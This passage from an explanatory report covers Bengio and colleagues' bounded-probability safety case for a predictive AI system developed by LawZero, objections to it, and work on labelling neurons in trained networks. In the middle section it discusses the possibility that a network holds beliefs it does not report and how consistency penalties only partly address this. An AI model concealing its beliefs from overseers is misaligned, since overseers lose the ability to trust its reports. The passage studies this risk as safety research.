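Bengio and colleagues group the possible untrained networks by how badly the networks score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most 1 in 10,000. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't select for harm. They have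 not measured either number in a working system.

The labels may not have their intended meaning, because the network could learn to treat "this drug is safe" as "people would say that this drug is safe". Bengio and colleagues agree that wording alone cannot fix a statement's meaning. They argue that whenever a source makes a claim, training makes the network evaluate the claim's truth as a possible explanation for why the source made it. One fact can explain claims from many sources, so they expect the network to learn about facts rather than only imitate the sources. They acknowledge that experiments must test this assumption. They have specified what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but not how to build it.

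A related objection is that the network might hold beliefs it does not report. Bengio and colleagues reply that the stated reasons help determine the answer, and that training penalises reasons that are inconsistent with one another. They concede that their reply does not cover beliefs the network cannot put into words.

The training data also limit the safety case. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the network's report that there is none may be honest but wrong, and the proof does not cover such mistakes. Developers add new evidence by retraining the network, so they don't have to edit rules by hand, but reviewers get no list of what has changed.

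The nonprofit LawZero, which is still developing the system, describes the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components.

### Finding readable parts in trained networks

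Some researchers look for explicit structure in existing networks instead of writing it themselves. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, researchers at Anthropic reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. But a person still has to label what each neuron does, and the label may be inaccurate. A neuron labelled "infection" might respond to the disease, to the word, or to hospital records in general. Researchers can test the label by changing the neuron's activity and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. They can't be sure that the neuron does nothing else, because they can test only the inputs they think to try.
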